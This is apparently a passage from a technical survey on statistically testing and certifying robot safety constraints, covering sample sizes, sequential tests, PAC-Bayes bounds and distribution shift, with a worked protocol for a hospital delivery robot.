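Stress tests are the practical way to study rare hazards. Suppose a child runs out of a doorway in one delivery in 2,000, and the constraint fails in 10% of staged versions of this event. The hazard would then cause harm about once in 20,000 deliveries. Testers using ordinary trials would need about 60,000 deliveries without an incident to rule out a rate that high.

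A stress test can easily favour one constraint over the other. For example, the hand-coded constraint will look good if testers pick cases because they defeat the learned one. Testers should therefore search equally hard for cases that defeat each constraint, and run both constraints on every case they find. They should also mark starting conditions from which no constraint could prevent harm, such as a person appearing 0.8 m ahead of a robot that is moving at 2 m/s and cannot swerve. Bhave and Khound recorded whether braking alone would have avoided contact from each of their high-speed starting conditions.

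### How many runs, and in how many places

Suppose a robot completes 288 runs without a collision. Its true collision rate may still be above zero. In a survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues recommend exact or Wilson intervals near zero, where the usual approximation is unreliable. The exact 95% upper limit after $n$ clean runs is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

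$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 288 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.0%. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested a humanoid robot in ten fixed layouts, each with a bin near the robot's straight path. Reusing the layouts for every filter makes the comparison fairer, but ten runs without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 26%.

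The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If 288 runs come from 24 maps with 12 starts each, as in Bhave and Khound's barrier study, a map with an awkward gap may cause trouble from several starts. Let $m$ be the number of runs per map and $\rho$ the correlation between runs on the same map. The runs then carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. The limit depends heavily on the correlation:

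| Runs on the same map | Effective number of runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 288 | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 137 | 2.2% |
| All share one fate | 24 | 12% |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so testers have to estimate the correlation from an earlier test in which some runs failed.

Extra starts on the same maps help less than extra maps. With 100 starts on each of the 24 maps and a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same map, 2,400 runs would count as about 220 independent runs. One start on each of 288 maps would count as 288. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point that claims about handling unseen objects depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Gao and colleagues add that when results vary mostly between sites, adding sites may help more than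 adding training runs.

Comparing two constraints takes more runs than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, each constraint needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For 10% against 5%, this is about 430 runs per constraint, or 860 in total. Robot experiments are usually much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes one team's standard of 50 runs per policy on each task and condition on real hardware. That many runs can distinguish 25% from 5%, but not 10% from 5%.

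A claim about generalisation gaps needs about four times as many runs, around 3,400 in total. It compares four violation rates instead of two, which roughly doubles the variance, so each rate needs about twice as many runs. A claim about the worst site also needs many runs, because after 12 runs without a violation in one building, the upper limit on the violation rate there is still 22%.

### Pairs and early stopping

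Running both constraints from the same starts can reduce these numbers. For example, if each is run from the same 150 starts, the rule might be violated in 15 runs and the learned constraint in 7, with both violated from 6 of the starts. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.08. The 6 shared failures don't help determine which constraint is safer, so an exact sign test uses only the 10 starts on which the results differ. The learned constraint does better on 9 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.02.

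If the violation rate is 10% for the rule and 5% for the learned constraint, about 220 shared starts are enough to detect the difference, provided the rule alone fails on 6% of them and the learned constraint alone fails on 1%. If the two constraints' failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of starts needed.

Runs from the same layout still belong together in the analysis. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) ran five policies three times each in 28 matched blocks, for 420 trials. Its confidence intervals come from resampling whole blocks, and its sign test counts blocks, not trials. If each building contains many starting points, the same methods can treat the building as the unit of analysis.

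If the testers respond to a close result by adding another 50 runs and repeating an ordinary statistical test, they raise the risk of declaring a winner by chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that allows the results to be checked repeatedly. The testers fix the error rate and the maximum number of runs, and a computer works out in advance which results justify stopping. In a towel-folding comparison with success rates of 56% and 92%, the test needed 19 to 23 runs per policy, depending on the maximum, instead of the 50 that the team carried out.

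The same paper shows that small differences can take many runs to confirm. One policy succeeded in 68% of runs in one mix of kitchen scenes and 59% in a mix that more often included distracting objects. The test was inconclusive after 100 runs in each mix. If those were the true rates, a confident answer would require allowing for about 500.

Other sequential tests can use graded scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

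$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big[\,1 + \xi\,(r_{1} - r_{0})\,\big]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two systems' scores and $\xi$ is a weight, all between 0 and 1. The testers stop when the total reaches 20. If the system with score $r_1$ is no better than the other, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the testers check it.

If a safe run scores 1, a violation scores 0, and $\xi$ is fixed at 0.5, each start on which only the hand-coded rule fails multiplies the total by 1.5. Eight such starts are enough if there are none on which only the learned constraint fails. Starts with equal scores leave the total unchanged, so the test needs many starts when violations are rare.

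Graded scores can reduce the number of runs needed. Across five simulated tasks, the new test with partial credit needed 598 runs, against 1,280 for the earlier test with yes-or-no scores and 2,000 for a fixed plan. Scoring violations by severity might have a similar effect.

Both tests assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which each job starts in the state the last one left, warns that sequential tests must allow for such dependence. One solution is to enter a single average score per building, but this can be very slow. With $\xi$ at its maximum of 1, a steady advantage of 5 points multiplies the total by only 1.05 per building, so it takes 62 buildings to reach 20. Testing a fixed number of buildings may therefore be more practical. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings, for teams with several rules and several learned constraints.

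### Separating the effects of buildings and people

When both buildings and people vary, a mixed model can estimate their effects together. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run contains a violation, $L$ be 1 for the learned constraint and $N$ be 1 in new conditions. For building $b$ and person $q$, a suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \alpha + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 LN + u_b + v_q + w_b L$$

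The terms $u_b$ and $v_q$ account for how danger varies among buildings and among people. The term $w_b$ lets the difference between the constraints vary from building to building. Without $w_b$, the model may understate the uncertainty about how the learned constraint will compare with the rule in the next building.

The coefficient $\beta_3$ compares the generalisation gaps on the log-odds scale, so it can rank the constraints differently from the simple subtraction. Suppose the learned constraint's violation rate rises from 1% to 3% and the rule's from 10% to 14%. The learned constraint has the smaller gap in percentage points, but its odds of a violation have tripled, while the rule's have risen by about half. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) fits a model of this type with effects for tasks and training runs, then converts its estimates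 back to percentage points. It also warns that its average effect over seven tasks is not a prediction for a new task.

### How the wrong constraint can win

A large, well-analysed test can still pick the wrong winner if the two sides differ in some other way.

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal caution | The safer constraint is also slower or leaves more deliveries unfinished | Run each at several settings and compare the whole curves |
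| Different perception | The winner changes when both get positions from an external tracker | Give both the same measurements |
| Test maps used in development | Results get worse on fresh maps | Keep a sealed set of maps and use it once |
| A single training seed | Retraining changes the winner | Train several times and report the spread |
| Extra safeguards doing the work | Collisions stay rare with the constraint switched off | Test the constraint and the safeguards separately and together |
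| Dependence on the nominal controller | The winner changes with the controller | Use at least two different controllers |

Unequal caution is easy to miss because every constraint has some setting that makes it stricter. Suppose the testers run each constraint at three settings:

| Extra delivery time | Violations with the rule | Violations with the learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 9% |
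| 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 4% |

Comparing the rule's loosest setting with the learned constraint's strictest would favor the learned constraint, 12% to 4%. Comparing the rule's strictest setting with the learned constraint's loosest would favor the rule, 9% to 2%. The full curves are more useful because they show that the learned constraint is better for a hospital that needs speed and the rule is better for one that can wait. Bhave and Khound ran their hand-designed barrier at four gains for this kind of comparison.

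A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, and a different seed can produce a different boundary from the same data. *Mulligan* notes that each policy in its real-world results comes from one training run, so the error bars cover variation between trials but not between training runs. Hand-coded rules can vary in a similar way, because another engineer might choose different quantities and margins. A test with five training seeds and one engineer measures this variation only for the learned constraints.

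Extra safeguards can hide a weak constraint. In addition to using a barrier, Bhave and Khound's quadrotor simulated each command before using it and braked if the result looked unsafe. It had no collisions with both the barrier and this check, but with the check alone it hit obstacles in 10 or 23 of 288 held-out runs, depending on how far ahead it simulated. The full system's lack of collisions therefore can't be credited to the barrier alone.

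### The nominal controller

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) gives a clear example of how much the nominal controller can matter. It compares three learned filters and no hand-coded ones. The first is a plain neural barrier, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. The second is an "in-distribution" barrier, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. The third is the paper's own conservative barrier, which gives unfamiliar states lower safety scores.

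In one task, a simulated robot had to use overhead images to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. Each filter was paired with a goal-seeking controller, one that imitated all the recorded runs, and one that imitated only the safe runs. The table gives the share of 50 runs with a collision, followed by the share that reached the goal. A run could collide and still reach the goal.

| Nominal controller | No filter | Plain barrier | In-distribution barrier | Conservative barrier |
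|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking | Not reported | 20%, 34% | 80%, 94% | 4%, 58% |
| Imitates all runs | 36%, 98% | 6%, 68% | 14%, 96% | 0%, 86% |
| Imitates safe runs | 22%, 92% | 16%, 78% | 10%, 98% | 0%, 94% |

A tester who used only the goal-seeking controller would conclude that the plain barrier was far safer than the in-distribution one. With the controller that imitated safe runs, the plain barrier had more collisions than the in-distribution one, but the difference (8 against 5 in 50 runs) could easily be chance. The conservative barrier had the fewest collisions with every controller, so its advantage is more convincing.

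Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier often violates the barrier condition for some state-action pairs. The nominal controller determines which pairs the filter has to evaluate. A controller that imitates the recorded runs keeps the robot near the states in those runs, where a learned barrier is more likely to be right. The safety of a valid hand-written barrier should depend less on the controller, so testing only with an imitating controller would probably favour the learned barrier.

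A safety filter that is poorly matched to the robot's controller can be worse than no filter. In a simulated swimming task with a speed limit, one nominal controller had a safety cost of 1.65, where acceptable values were below 1. Adding the in-distribution barrier raised the cost to 11.75, while the conservative barrier lowered it to 0.19. In a simpler navigation task, where the filters received the robot's position directly, the plain and conservative barriers had no collisions with any controller.

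Tabbara and Sibai did not tune the barriers in the swimming task quite equally. They chose the best special settings for each of three trained versions of the conservative and in-distribution barriers. The plain barrier lacked those settings, so it could be tuned less. The extra tuning may have helped the conservative barrier, but the in-distribution barrier also received it and still did badly.

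*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) optimises the nominal controller and the filter together, because a filter can disturb a controller that was stable on its own. This makes sense for a finished product, but a comparison of learned and hand-coded constraints would have to do it for both or neither.

### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run thousands of layouts, repeat starting conditions exactly and stage crashes that would injure real people. It is well suited to finding hard cases, comparing training seeds and drawing trade-off curves. It also provides the true position of everything, which makes it easy to tell whether a failure came from a bad constraint boundary or from bad perception.

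A simulator cannot reveal a hazard that nobody put into it. If an engineer forgets about glass doors when hand-coding a rule and also builds the simulator, the rule will pass every test in simulation. A learned constraint has a similar advantage when its training and test runs use the same simulated brakes, sensors and pedestrians. Only real trials can show how long the robot takes to stop on a mopped floor, or what people do when it approaches.

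*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a small number of real ones. In the simplest version, testers repeat some real trials in the simulator and use the difference between the real and simulated results to correct the simulator's average. Suppose 5,000 simulated runs have a violation rate of 4%, and in 100 matched trials the real robot has 7 violations and the simulated one has 5. The difference is 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

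The uncertainty depends mostly on the 100 real trials. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in only 4 of them, the margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 5 points from the real trials alone. Running another 50,000 simulations would hardly change that margin. If the simulated outcomes often differ from the real ones, the simulations may not help at all.

### A protocol for a delivery robot

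Suppose a hospital group wants to choose between a learned constraint and a stopping-distance rule for a robot that will work in new buildings. The following test would be expensive, but it is about the smallest that could reliably distinguish a 10% violation rate from a 5% one under the stated assumptions.

1. The testers state the claim that the learned constraint has a lower violation rate in new buildings. They count any contact as a violation, along with any moment when the robot is within 0.3 m of a person and moving faster than 0.3 m/s. An external tracking system does the scoring.

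2. Both sides use the same robot, laser scanner, person detector, filter equation and route planner. Each side gets 40 hours in the same 15 development buildings and the same number of trial runs. Three engineers independently write a rule, and the learning team trains its constraint with three seeds, with the hours for all three versions coming out of the same budget.

3. The teams adjust both constraints until each adds 10% to the average delivery time in the development buildings. They also save a stricter and a looser setting of each for simulated trade-off curves. The testers then freeze everything.

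4. Someone outside both teams draws 30 new buildings at random from the places where the group plans to use the robot. Sixty volunteers each visit six of them, which gives 12 starts per building and 360 in total. Both constraints run from every start, for 720 runs. If the differences between the constraints have correlations of 0.05 within a building and 0.02 within a volunteer, the 360 starts count as about 218 independent ones. This is roughly what the paired calculation requires, provided that the three versions of each constraint perform similarly.

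5. The order of the constraints is random, and neither the volunteer nor the operator knows which one is running. The robot wears padding and travels at no more than 1 m/s. A supervisor, who is also unaware of which constraint is running, holds a separate stop button, and each press counts as a violation. Every morning, the testers repeat one reference run to check that the robot hasn't changed. They end the trial early only if continuing would be unsafe.

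6. Tests at 2 m/s use moving dummies instead of people. The testers try a wet floor and a heavy load separately and then together. They also stage hazards such as a child running from a doorway, a person on crutches and a glass door. For each hazard, 59 independent runs without a failure would put the 95% upper limit just below 5%. They repeat part of this test with a nominal controller that imitates human operators.

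7. The testers analyse the main results once, after the last building. They resample whole buildings to get a 95% interval for the difference in violation rates, and use a mixed model to check whether the volunteers change the answer. They call one constraint safer only if the interval excludes zero in its favour and its delivery success is at most 3 percentage points lower. Otherwise, they report that the test was undecided. They publish the generalisation gaps and the worst building's results too, but draw no firm conclusion from them because the test is too small.

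8. Each team then gets two hours to adapt its constraint in each of ten buildings, chosen at random from the 30. The engineers may measure the brakes and floor again, and the learning team may record new demonstrations. Both constraints run from fresh starts, so that the hospital can see what two hours of local work buys with each.

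## Guarantees for environments not yet seen

A test in 30 buildings shows how a robot behaved there, but a hospital group also wants an upper bound on the violation rate in untested buildings. Statistical learning theory can provide one for both hand-coded and learned constraints. The bound gets looser the more freely designers use the sampled environments to choose the constraint.

### What the limit assumes

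Suppose a robot runs once in each of $N$ environments and breaks the safety requirement in a share $\hat r$ of them. Let $r$ be its violation rate over all the environments it might meet. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) assumes that the sampled environments and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The testers don't have to describe that distribution or list how the environments differ. But if they visit only hospitals that volunteered, the upper limit on $r$ applies only to hospitals of the kind that volunteer.

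$N$ counts environments, not runs, and the limit applies to the average violation rate over environments, not to the rate in the worst one.

### A rule fixed before the data

The simplest case is a rule that the engineer fixes before anyone draws the sample. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the limit in a few steps. Let $U_i$ be 1 if the robot breaks the requirement in environment $i$ and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for any $t > 0$,

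$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,t\sum_i (r - U_i)}\Big] \le e^{Nt^2/8}$$

The quantity inside the brackets is large when the sample makes the rule look safer than it is. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity exceeds some level is at most its average divided by that level. The chance that the sample flatters the rule by more than $s$ is therefore

$$P(r - \hat r > s) \ \le\ e^{Nt^2/8 - Nts}$$

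The right-hand side is smallest at $t = 4s$, where it equals $e^{-2Ns^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives a limit that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$r \ \le\ \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the margin is $\sqrt{4.61/2000}$, or 4.8 percentage points. If the robot broke the requirement in 5% of the sampled environments, its true rate is at most 9.8%. The 99% means that at most 1% of random samples of 1,000 environments would understate the true rate by more than the margin.

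Halving the margin takes four times as many environments. With only 30 buildings, the margin is 28 percentage points, so most teams that want a useful limit rely on simulated environments.

### The best of 100 settings

Now suppose the engineer tries 100 gain settings in the same 1,000 environments and keeps the one with the fewest violations. Each setting has up to a 1% chance that its measured violation rate is more than 4.8 percentage points below its true rate. If that chance were exactly 1% for every setting and the errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one measured rate was that far too low, and the engineer might well pick that setting.

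Adding up the chances of error for all $k$ settings gives at most $k e^{-2Ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives a limit that holds for every setting at once, including the winner:

$$r \ \le\ \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For 100 settings, the margin is 6.8 points, and for 10,000 it is still only 8.3 points. Calculating the margin requires knowing how many settings were tried. An engineer who rewrites a rule after watching the robot in the sampled environments has also searched through alternatives, but nobody knows how many. A hand-coded rule therefore has the 4.8-point margin only if its author finished it before seeing the sample.

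### A learned controller

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so counting them gives no limit. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the count with a measure of how far training moved the controller.

Before seeing the sample, the designers choose a prior $P_0$, which spreads weight over possible controllers. Training then produces a posterior $P$ that gives more weight to controllers that did well. The robot uses a controller drawn at random from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following limit holds for whatever posterior the training produces:

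$$r(P) \ \le\ \hat r(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $r(P)$ is the average violation rate in new environments for controllers drawn from $P$, and $\hat r(P)$ is their average rate in the sample. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if training left the weights unchanged and grows as the posterior $P$ moves away from the prior $P_0$. If the prior treats $k$ settings equally and training picks one, the divergence is $\ln k$, so a divergence of 10 corresponds to picking one setting out of about 22,000. Spreading the weight over several good settings gives a smaller divergence. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) calls the simple count crude when many settings have very similar losses.

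The logarithm under the root accounts for the required confidence and is about 8.75 here. Even if training changed nothing, making the divergence zero, this term alone would give a margin of 6.6 points. With a divergence of 10, the margin is $\sqrt{(10+8.75)/2000}$, or 9.7 points.

These formulas are loose when violations are rare, because a rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than a rate near 50%. Majumdar and colleagues report a tighter version that accounts for this. The table shows both versions for a measured rate of 5%.

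| Constraint | Simple margin | Simple limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed in advance | 4.8 points | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Best of 100 settings | 6.8 points | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| Learned, divergence of 10 | 9.7 points | 14.7% | 10.4% |

Flexibility makes the limit less certain, but the margins don't show which constraint failed less often in the sample. If a learned constraint failed in 2% of the sample and a fixed rule in 8%, adding the margins would give simple limits of 11.7% and 12.8%, so the learned constraint would still have the better guarantee.

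A good prior also reduces the penalty, and a hand-coded rule can provide that prior. Majumdar and colleagues centred one of their priors on a simple hand-designed steering rule, so only departures from that rule added to the penalty.

### Testing again on fresh environments

The penalty for learning disappears if the team freezes the controller and tests it on a fresh sample of environments. The controller can't have adapted to environments drawn after training ended, so the formula for a fixed rule applies. With 1,000 fresh environments, the margin is again 4.8 points, and 246 would be enough to match the 9.7 points from the PAC-Bayes formula. A team with 1,000 environments in total could therefore hold back a quarter of them for testing without widening the PAC-Bayes margin, although it would have less training data. If the team then uses the fresh sample to choose among 100 versions of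 the controller, the margin widens again.

A fresh test also avoids a problem with the PAC-Bayes limit, which covers the average over randomly drawn controllers, while a hospital installs only one. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that covers a single drawn controller. For the same $N$ and confidence, this version's margin is 12.3 points if its own measure of divergence is 10.

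The PAC-Bayes formula is still useful as a training target, because minimising it discourages overfitting. Majumdar and colleagues trained one grasping network to minimise the formula and another solely for success on the training objects. On objects not used in training, the first network succeeded 82% of the time and the second 78%.

### Limits and measured rates on robots

In their main experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving at a fixed 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. The vehicle measured distances along 20 rays and steered away from nearby obstacles. The researchers wrote the steering rule by hand but left two parameters open, and the algorithm assigned weights to 50 combinations of their values. After training in 1,000 environments, the certified limit on the collision rate was 12.1%, and the measured rate in 100,000 new environments was about 8.8%. Increasing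 the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 lowered the limit from 17.8% to 9.6%, but the measured rate fell only from 8.7% to 8.3%.

They also trained a more flexible version with ten adjustable weights. With 100 environments, its guaranteed limit was 22.4%, worse than the simpler version's 17.8%. Despite this weaker guarantee, it collided in fewer of the new environments, 7.5% compared with 8.7%.

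The table also includes their other experiments and three from *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), which used priors learned from demonstrations. All the limits hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Limit on failures | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 simulated | 11.4% | 2 of 20 real flights |
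| Simulated arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Arm grasping mugs | 500 simulated | 7.0% | 1.6% simulated, 0–4% real |
| Arm pushing boxes, easy version | 1,000 simulated | 11.2% | 6.3% simulated, 7–20% real |
| Simulated robot crossing a furnished room | 1,000 | 25.9% | 20.1% |

Every failure rate in simulation is below its limit. The results on real robots are harder to interpret. The drone failed in two of 20 flights, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 32%. The box-pushing arm's failure rate exceeded its limit in two of three sets of trials. The paper attributes this to imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms, but with 15 boxes per set, chance could also explain it. The theory's guarantee does not cover a real arm when the sample came from a simulator.

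Most of these experiments certify a whole controller, and the grasping and pushing failures aren't safety violations. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to addressing learned constraints. Hsu and colleagues trained a safety filter with a backup policy that takes over near danger, then used PAC-Bayes to guarantee average performance and safety rates of 70–90% in unseen indoor spaces. The safety part of this guarantee averages the worst moment of each run, so a long safe stretch doesn't offset a collision. They tested a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real spaces. They compared their filter with other learning methods but didn't compare it with a hand-coded rule.

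It is worth checking what a limit measures before quoting it. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) reports a limit of 21.55% for a simulated drone, and the measured value was 18.43%. Both figures describe how much of the flight the drone lost by crashing, not how often it crashed. *PAC-DP* (2026) applies the theory to a policy that imitates demonstrations and tests it on a real robot arm. Its limit is on the training loss, which doesn't translate directly into a rate of harm.

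Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adds another difficulty because each observation depends on the ones before it. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit that accounts for how quickly this dependence fades and gets informative certificates for several simulated control tasks.

### Conformal prediction and the scenario approach

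Conformal prediction sets the threshold at which an existing danger score triggers a warning. Suppose a team has scored 99 simulated encounters that ended in contact. If it sets the threshold at the 95th highest score, the warning would have triggered in 95 of them. For the next encounter that would end in contact, the chance of a warning is at least 95%. This requires the recorded encounters and the next one to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee covers only the warning, so the robot may still hit someone if it brakes too late.

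*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to decide when a robot handling a bottle should switch to a fallback controller before it spills. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) learns the warning itself from human feedback. It uses only the first unsafe state in each run, so its guarantee applies to whole runs, not individual time steps.

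In the scenario approach, engineers choose the adjustable numbers in a design so that the design works in every sampled situation. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the result as a limit on the chance that a new situation breaks the design, with a level of confidence in that limit. In the corridor, engineers might measure the robot's stopping distance on 1,000 randomly drawn floors and use the longest distance in their rule. They could then be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of floors from the same distribution need more room. With ten adjustable numbers instead of one, the limit rises to about 1.9%, provided the problem is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

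The unit to which a risk limit applies can differ between papers. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) bounds the risk that a policy fails in an unseen environment. *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (2024) starts with the chance of being unsafe at the next time step. A 1% chance per step would allow an average of ten violations in a run of 1,000 steps, so the paper also bounds the average number of violations over a run.

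### When the distribution changes

All the limits so far fail if the new environments come from a different distribution. Some methods allow a change of limited size. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the divergence of the new distribution from the training one is at most $B$. The old rate $r$ and the new rate $r'$ must then satisfy

$$r'\ln\frac{r'}{r} + (1-r')\ln\frac{1-r'}{1-r} \ \le\ B$$

They tested this with $B = 0.0819$, for obstacles whose average radius grew by 0.11 m. A shift of that size could raise a true collision rate of 5% to about 16%. With 5,000 training environments, the limit under the shift was 19.7%, although the robot collided in only 8.2% of the new environments. Without the shift, the limit was 7.0% and the measured rate was 5.4%.

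This kind of divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes environments that could not occur in the old one. For example, if no training building could have a ramp, no value of $B$ covers a hospital with even a gentle ramp.

In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the old environments would have to move to become the new ones. If this distance is at most $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $L\rho$, where $L$ is the controller's sensitivity to changes in the environment. They object that the earlier method applies the same penalty to every controller.

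Stopping distance shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose braking strength in the new buildings differs by an average of 0.2 m/s² and is at least 1 m/s² on every floor. The average stopping distance then grows by at most 0.4 m for a robot driving at 2 m/s, and by at most 0.1 m at 1 m/s. The method needs a graded loss like this one because a yes-or-no measure of violation can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change. Herceg and Antunes derive their certificates for linear systems and check them with a numerical example.

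With either approach, the user has to choose the size of the shift because it can't be determined from the training sample. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a larger Wasserstein radius makes the policy more conservative. The user also chooses how to measure distance between environments, which determines what kinds of change the guarantee covers.

A new country therefore falls outside the guarantee unless somebody can justify a limit on how much it differs from the first. The floors, beds and walking habits may all change together. Testing another 10,000 corridors in the first country would shrink the margin there but provide no evidence about the second. The same applies to users. If the sample contained only adults and 10% of future encounters involve children, a 9.8% limit on the violation rate for adults becomes 18.8% overall, because every encounter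 with a child might end in a violation. A group can get a valid limit for new countries by drawing its test countries at random from all those it plans to enter, but $N$ is then the number of countries. With 20 countries, the margin for a fixed rule is 34 percentage points.

Farid and colleagues use a broken limit as evidence that the distribution has changed. Suppose the limit is 10% and the robot breaks the requirement in 8 of 20 new corridors. If the limit still held, a result that bad would have at most a 2.7% chance. The team trained an arm to grasp mugs with a 10% limit on failures, then gave it bowls. Their detector flagged the change after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. It doesn't respond to changes that don't affect performance, such as a new wall colour, but it can flag a change only after the robot has performed poorly. Scoring near misses can provide an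 earlier warning, as in the team's drone test, where the penalty rose as the drone got closer to an obstacle.

### Proofs that need a model instead of a sample

A hand-coded barrier can come with a different kind of proof. If the function $h = d - v^2/(2a)$ uses a braking strength $a$ that the robot can always achieve, then in every corridor, including rare ones and ones nobody sampled, its filter prevents contact with a person standing still. But the proof holds only while the values for distance, speed and braking are correct.

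*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this limitation for a four-legged robot. Its planner guarantees safety for disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s. If a disturbance is already near that limit, the mismatch between the planner's model and the walking controller can push the total over it, and the proof no longer applies. The real robot finished its obstacle runs without a collision using either a model-based walking controller or a learned one.

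Majumdar and colleagues argue that worst-case methods are often impractical for unknown environments. Engineers can measure a robot's dynamics, but they can't realistically describe every arrangement of obstacles. Requiring an emergency manoeuvre that always works can make the robot extremely cautious, and assuming that obstacles are widely spaced rules out many real places.

A learned constraint can have a worst-case proof, as with Lindemann and colleagues' conditions for a valid learned barrier, and a hand-coded rule can have a statistical one. An engineer can combine the two types of proof by designing a barrier that uses the longest stopping distance measured on the 1,000 sampled floors. The barrier proof then covers any layout, and the sample gives a statistical limit on how often a floor will be too slippery for the barrier. If the robot moves to a country with different floors, the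 engineer has to repeat the braking measurements but can keep the barrier proof.

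## Results on new layouts, surfaces and robots

Few researchers have tested a learned constraint and a hand-coded one on the same robot in environments new to both. Bhave and Khound came closest, using a learned barrier and a hand-designed one in turn in the same controller. Most other studies compare learned constraints only with each other. The large comparisons of rules and learning come from self-driving cars, but they test whole planners, so they are less direct evidence about constraints.

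### The closure condition

Bhave and Khound apply one learned barrier, defined relative to a single obstacle, to every obstacle on a map. This works on any map only if the relative coordinates contain everything needed to predict how they will change. Write $z$ for the coordinates and $u$ for the command. The coordinates "close" if

$$\dot z = F(z, u)$$

where $F$ is the same function for every obstacle and every map.

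On a level corridor floor, the robot's speed, its distance to a standing person and the brake command are enough to predict how the speed and distance will change. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, and the speed falls at the rate of braking. On a ramp, they aren't enough, because the same brake command slows the robot at different rates uphill and downhill. Adding the slope to $z$ solves the problem.

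If the coordinates close, a barrier condition that holds over a range of $z$ holds for every obstacle within that range, because the map can affect the barrier only through $z$. If something is missing, Bhave and Khound treat it as an unknown, $\xi$, and require the condition to hold for its worst value:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \max_{u}\ \dot h(z, u, \xi) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(z)$$

They also give a counting test that a designer can apply before training. For an aircraft moving in a vertical plane, six numbers describe the aircraft and three describe a round obstacle. Shifting both together sideways or upwards makes no difference, which removes two of the nine, so the coordinates need seven independent quantities. Coordinates that leave out the direction to the obstacle supply only six. A shortfall doesn't prove that a barrier will fail, but it is a reason to check.

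It did fail in this case, because the aircraft brakes weakly when it approaches an obstacle from below. Bhave and Khound started the aircraft at speed from below an obstacle 288 times, and braking alone could have prevented contact in 65 of them. The aircraft crashed in 16 of those 65 with the barrier that lacked the direction, and in 5 with one that included it. From above, where the brakes are stronger, the two barriers did about equally well (4 and 5 crashes in 203). In runs that started from rest, the difference was too small to be convincing, so an ordinary test could have missed the fault.

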